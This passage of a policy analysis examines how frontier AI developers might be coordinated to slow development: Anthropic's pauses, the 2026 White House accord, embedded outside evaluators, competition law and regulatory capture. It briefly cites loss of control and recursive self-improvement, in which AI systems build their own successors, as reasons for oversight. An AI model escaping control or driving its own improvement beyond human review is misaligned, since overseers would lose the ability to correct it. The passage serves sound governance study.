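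Several things could explain why companies show restraint while their rivals stay outside. A developer may gain more from caution than the invented G of 6 suggests. OpenAI had just had a serious incident, and the state of California later sued it over what the attorney general called a "loss of control". Amodei (2026) describes recruitment as another motive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He is describing his own strategy, but competition for a small number of researchers is a plausible reason for a developer to act first.

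The pauses were also mostly short, which keeps L low. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks and will be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The company would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too. This is only one company's offer, but it is the most direct evidence available of how much the competitive loss matters.

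Critics on the safety side think 14 days achieves almost nothing. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff, and calls for stopping instead. Amodei's response to general calls for a pause is that one would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that both companies meanwhile kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, but has since put further general releases on hold until it can better detect misuse.

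Developers differ from most earlier partners when a partnership asks for months of delay, but they seem much more like those partners when it asks for reports or inspections. The evidence for this is a few months of conduct by two companies, both under unusual public pressure.

### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing" and which nobody can enforce in court.

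Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common testing method or auditor. The companies are to meet and agree on standards themselves.

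At first the accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced several deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the New Delhi commitments. Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor, but not whether the auditor has access to anything important.

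The terms on which evaluators work with AI developers can vary considerably. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six employees can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

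| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can say whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited reviews | Needs Anthropic's approval |
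| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on agreed questions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

The details of Anthropic's arrangements come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The details of the two OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's public statements.

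Altman had promised "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

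Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments. If so, OpenAI could comply with a weak collective standard that was easier to meet than its own promise. A convener should check what likely members have already promised and write terms at least as demanding.

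Giving outside evaluators formal access can also mean little if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. Whoever is right, an agreement on outside evaluation should state what information staff may give evaluators and protect staff who share it.

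### Eighteen months is a long time in AI

BSR's average of 18 months from early discussions to launch was tolerable for leaded petrol, which refiners had sold since the 1920s. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time for the length of task that AI systems can complete at roughly four months. Eighteen months is 4.5 doublings, and

2^4.5 ≈ 23.

Suppose talks last a year and a half, and when they begin the best models can handle a task that takes a skilled person ten hours. If the trend holds, the best models at the launch could handle tasks that take about 226 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. The trend may not hold, and danger need not grow in proportion to task length. But the tests that partners negotiated for the first set of models could easily be of little use by the launch.

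Simpler arrangements have been much faster. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. Anthropic announced a partnership on evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture six days later, and the six companies signed the accord after 17 days. METR got access to Anthropic after 33 days, and OpenAI's agreements came after 65. Each arrangement either involved only two parties or left the difficult terms open.

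This suggests starting with separate agreements between developers and evaluators, all on the same published terms, while the wider partnership is still forming. Using an existing host organisation would be faster than setting up a new foundation. The partners should define their obligations by what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack without help, because a list of named models would soon be out of date. Even with a review every six months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow almost threefold (1.5 doublings) between reviews.

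### A survey of 32 companies and other private actors

Companies may be more willing to accept binding rules than governments assume. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* surveyed 32 private-sector actors about their role in international AI governance. A plurality thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisation and the public.

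This is weak evidence about frontier developers. A plurality is only the largest group, which with three possible answers could be as few as 12 of the 32. The researchers say the sample can't establish the position of the private sector as a whole, and frontier developers are a tiny part of that sector. Organisations that answer a survey on AI governance may also be unusually interested in it. And a company can easily favour accountability in general but oppose a particular bill, as the American oil companies did with the rule on publishing their taxes.

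Still, the answer makes sense under the participation condition. A rule that binds every rival removes the competitive loss, so a firm that would lose 18 by acting alone would gain 2 if everyone had to act. Some firms may have the less attractive reason that they can afford compliance and their smaller competitors can't.

The researchers propose three design principles: role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability. They want access, information, responsibility and accountability defined in advance, so that economic power does not determine who has influence.

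In a partnership with developers, role-based participation could mean that a company supplies incident data and can comment on technical drafts, but has no vote on the limits that apply to it. Independently assessable reporting would rule out most of the Hiroshima reports in their present form, because nobody outside the companies can check them. Structural accountability, the vaguest of the three, would at least require agreed consequences for a company that stops cooperating.

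### Signing together, and the problem of competition law

A minimum-participation clause suits developers because none of them is bound until enough others have joined. The clause should name the companies that must join rather than set a market-share threshold, since shares of the AI market are difficult to define and one new model can change them.

However, every named company then has a veto. The convener can't assume that all of them would agree, since Meta has refused the EU's code and xAI has signed only part of it. Leaving out one company works only if it is small. In the invented example, the others will still join without a company that has less than 10% of their rivals' business, but not without one that has 20%.

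Chinese developers are a harder case. One option is to start the partnership without them and release members from their obligations if an outsider's model passes an agreed level. Members would then worry less about being overtaken, but somebody independent would have to judge whether a model had passed that level, because members tired of the agreement would have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

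Competing AI companies that agree to delay products or restrict output risk breaking competition law, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. A government can help by setting the waiting period itself, so that companies don't have to agree on one with their competitors, or by granting an exemption limited to safety. Sharing test methods and incident reports is less risky than agreeing on release dates, provided the companies don't discuss prices or product plans.

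A partnership that includes governments therefore has an advantage over an industry club. But governments should publish any exemption and give it an end date, because companies that meet regularly to discuss how fast to develop AI may also start coordinating on other matters.

### Purchases, access and the Frontier AI Collaborative

Donors persuaded vaccine makers to expand production by promising to buy the vaccines, but they could hardly pay AI developers enough to slow down. When L was 5, a payment of 3 was enough to bring in the first firm, but with L at 20 it would take 18. Donors put $1.5 billion into the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years in evaluation alone (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026)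 notes that Anthropic was citing a potential market of $30 trillion before going public.

Access may be a better reward than money. Governments could offer certain contracts, or help with electricity supply and security, only to developers that accept outside assessment. Only members would get these benefits, so they count fully towards G. But a government that wants the best model for its own defence or health service may be unwilling to exclude the company that makes it.

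*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposed a partnership closer to the vaccine model. The "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be an international public-private partnership that gives underserved countries access to advanced AI. It could buy access from existing developers or pay for new systems suited to those countries' needs. Developers would not have to slow down, so their competitive loss would be small, and they would gain customers. The Collaborative would also have supporters, since governments put capacity-building first in the submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue.

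Ho and colleagues themselves raise two problems. Lack of access is only one reason why poor countries benefit less from AI, and spreading powerful systems more widely may also spread dangerous uses. The collaborative could reduce the second risk by buying only from developers that pass an outside assessment, much as health agencies buy only vaccines that meet their standards. It is a sensible response to unequal access, but its purchases would probably be too small to change how a developer trains its leading models, so it would do little about the problem of pace.

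### Outside assessment that companies do not control

Assessment helps every other option, because a company will not slow down for long if it suspects that its rivals are cheating. In September, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argue that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. They also argue that the evaluator should control its own reports, and that each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise.

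A convener could adopt these conditions with little change. They would exclude some current arrangements, or at least raise questions about them. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so the partners would need to check what other business it has with Anthropic. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. An evaluator that hopes to be bought has a reason to please the potential buyer, and Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

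The more basic problem is that the companies choose and often pay their evaluators. METR avoids part of this by refusing payment, although it depends on companies for access to their models and free use of them (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

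A partnership could provide the pool. Each developer would pay a fee, and the secretariat would choose and rotate the evaluators. The money would not be hard to find. Anthropic's planned investment comes to at least $200 million a year. If six developers each paid a tenth of that, the pool would have $120 million a year, many times the income of the Global Water Partnership. The fees should be due several years in advance, regardless of what the evaluators find. Otherwise, a company could respond to a bad report by leaving.

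Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas Anthropic does not have to act on the findings METR can publish.

### A law behind the partnership, and who writes it

The proposals for Congress in Amodei's November essay, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would supply some of that power. Developers would have to assess risks before they train models or use them internally, accept embedded evaluators, observe the 60- to 90-day wait and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine each model, and the government could block any it judged unsafe.

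Even an uncertain law would help a voluntary partnership. If the threat of a law carries an expected loss of 3 for firms outside the partnership, as in the earlier example, the threshold now falls from 90% to 75%. Getting the first developer to join would take an expected loss of 18, so the threat would have to be both likely and severe.

Legal backing for the accord is currently uncertain at best. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law, but President Trump can veto it (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026)). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that people cannot control. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed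 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

When leading companies help design laws, there is a risk of capture, where the rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, says that rules written around developers with large legal teams would let them shut out competitors, and that Amodei offers no way to keep the regulator itself in check. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but asks why the company winning the race should have such a large say in setting the rules.

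The charge fits some proposals better than others. Audits would be harder for a small entrant to afford than for Anthropic, but the waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would mostly bind the leaders. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would more likely ask for the opposite.

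Mowshowitz is more worried that companies will comply only on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its own use, and he doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard to game. WHO's rules would partly address both problems. Under them, companies can supply evidence but can't pay for work on standards or lend staff to it. A body that followed those rules would need its own technical staff, at salaries that could compete with the developers'.

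A convener could start from the accord's deadlines. By the end of January 2027, the six signatories should have auditors and internal standards, and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the same time. The convener could ask the companies to accept common terms for evaluators and to pay into a shared fund, neither of which requires agreement on pace. Meanwhile, the partners could draft the waiting period and have it take effect only once every named developer has signed or a government has made it law.
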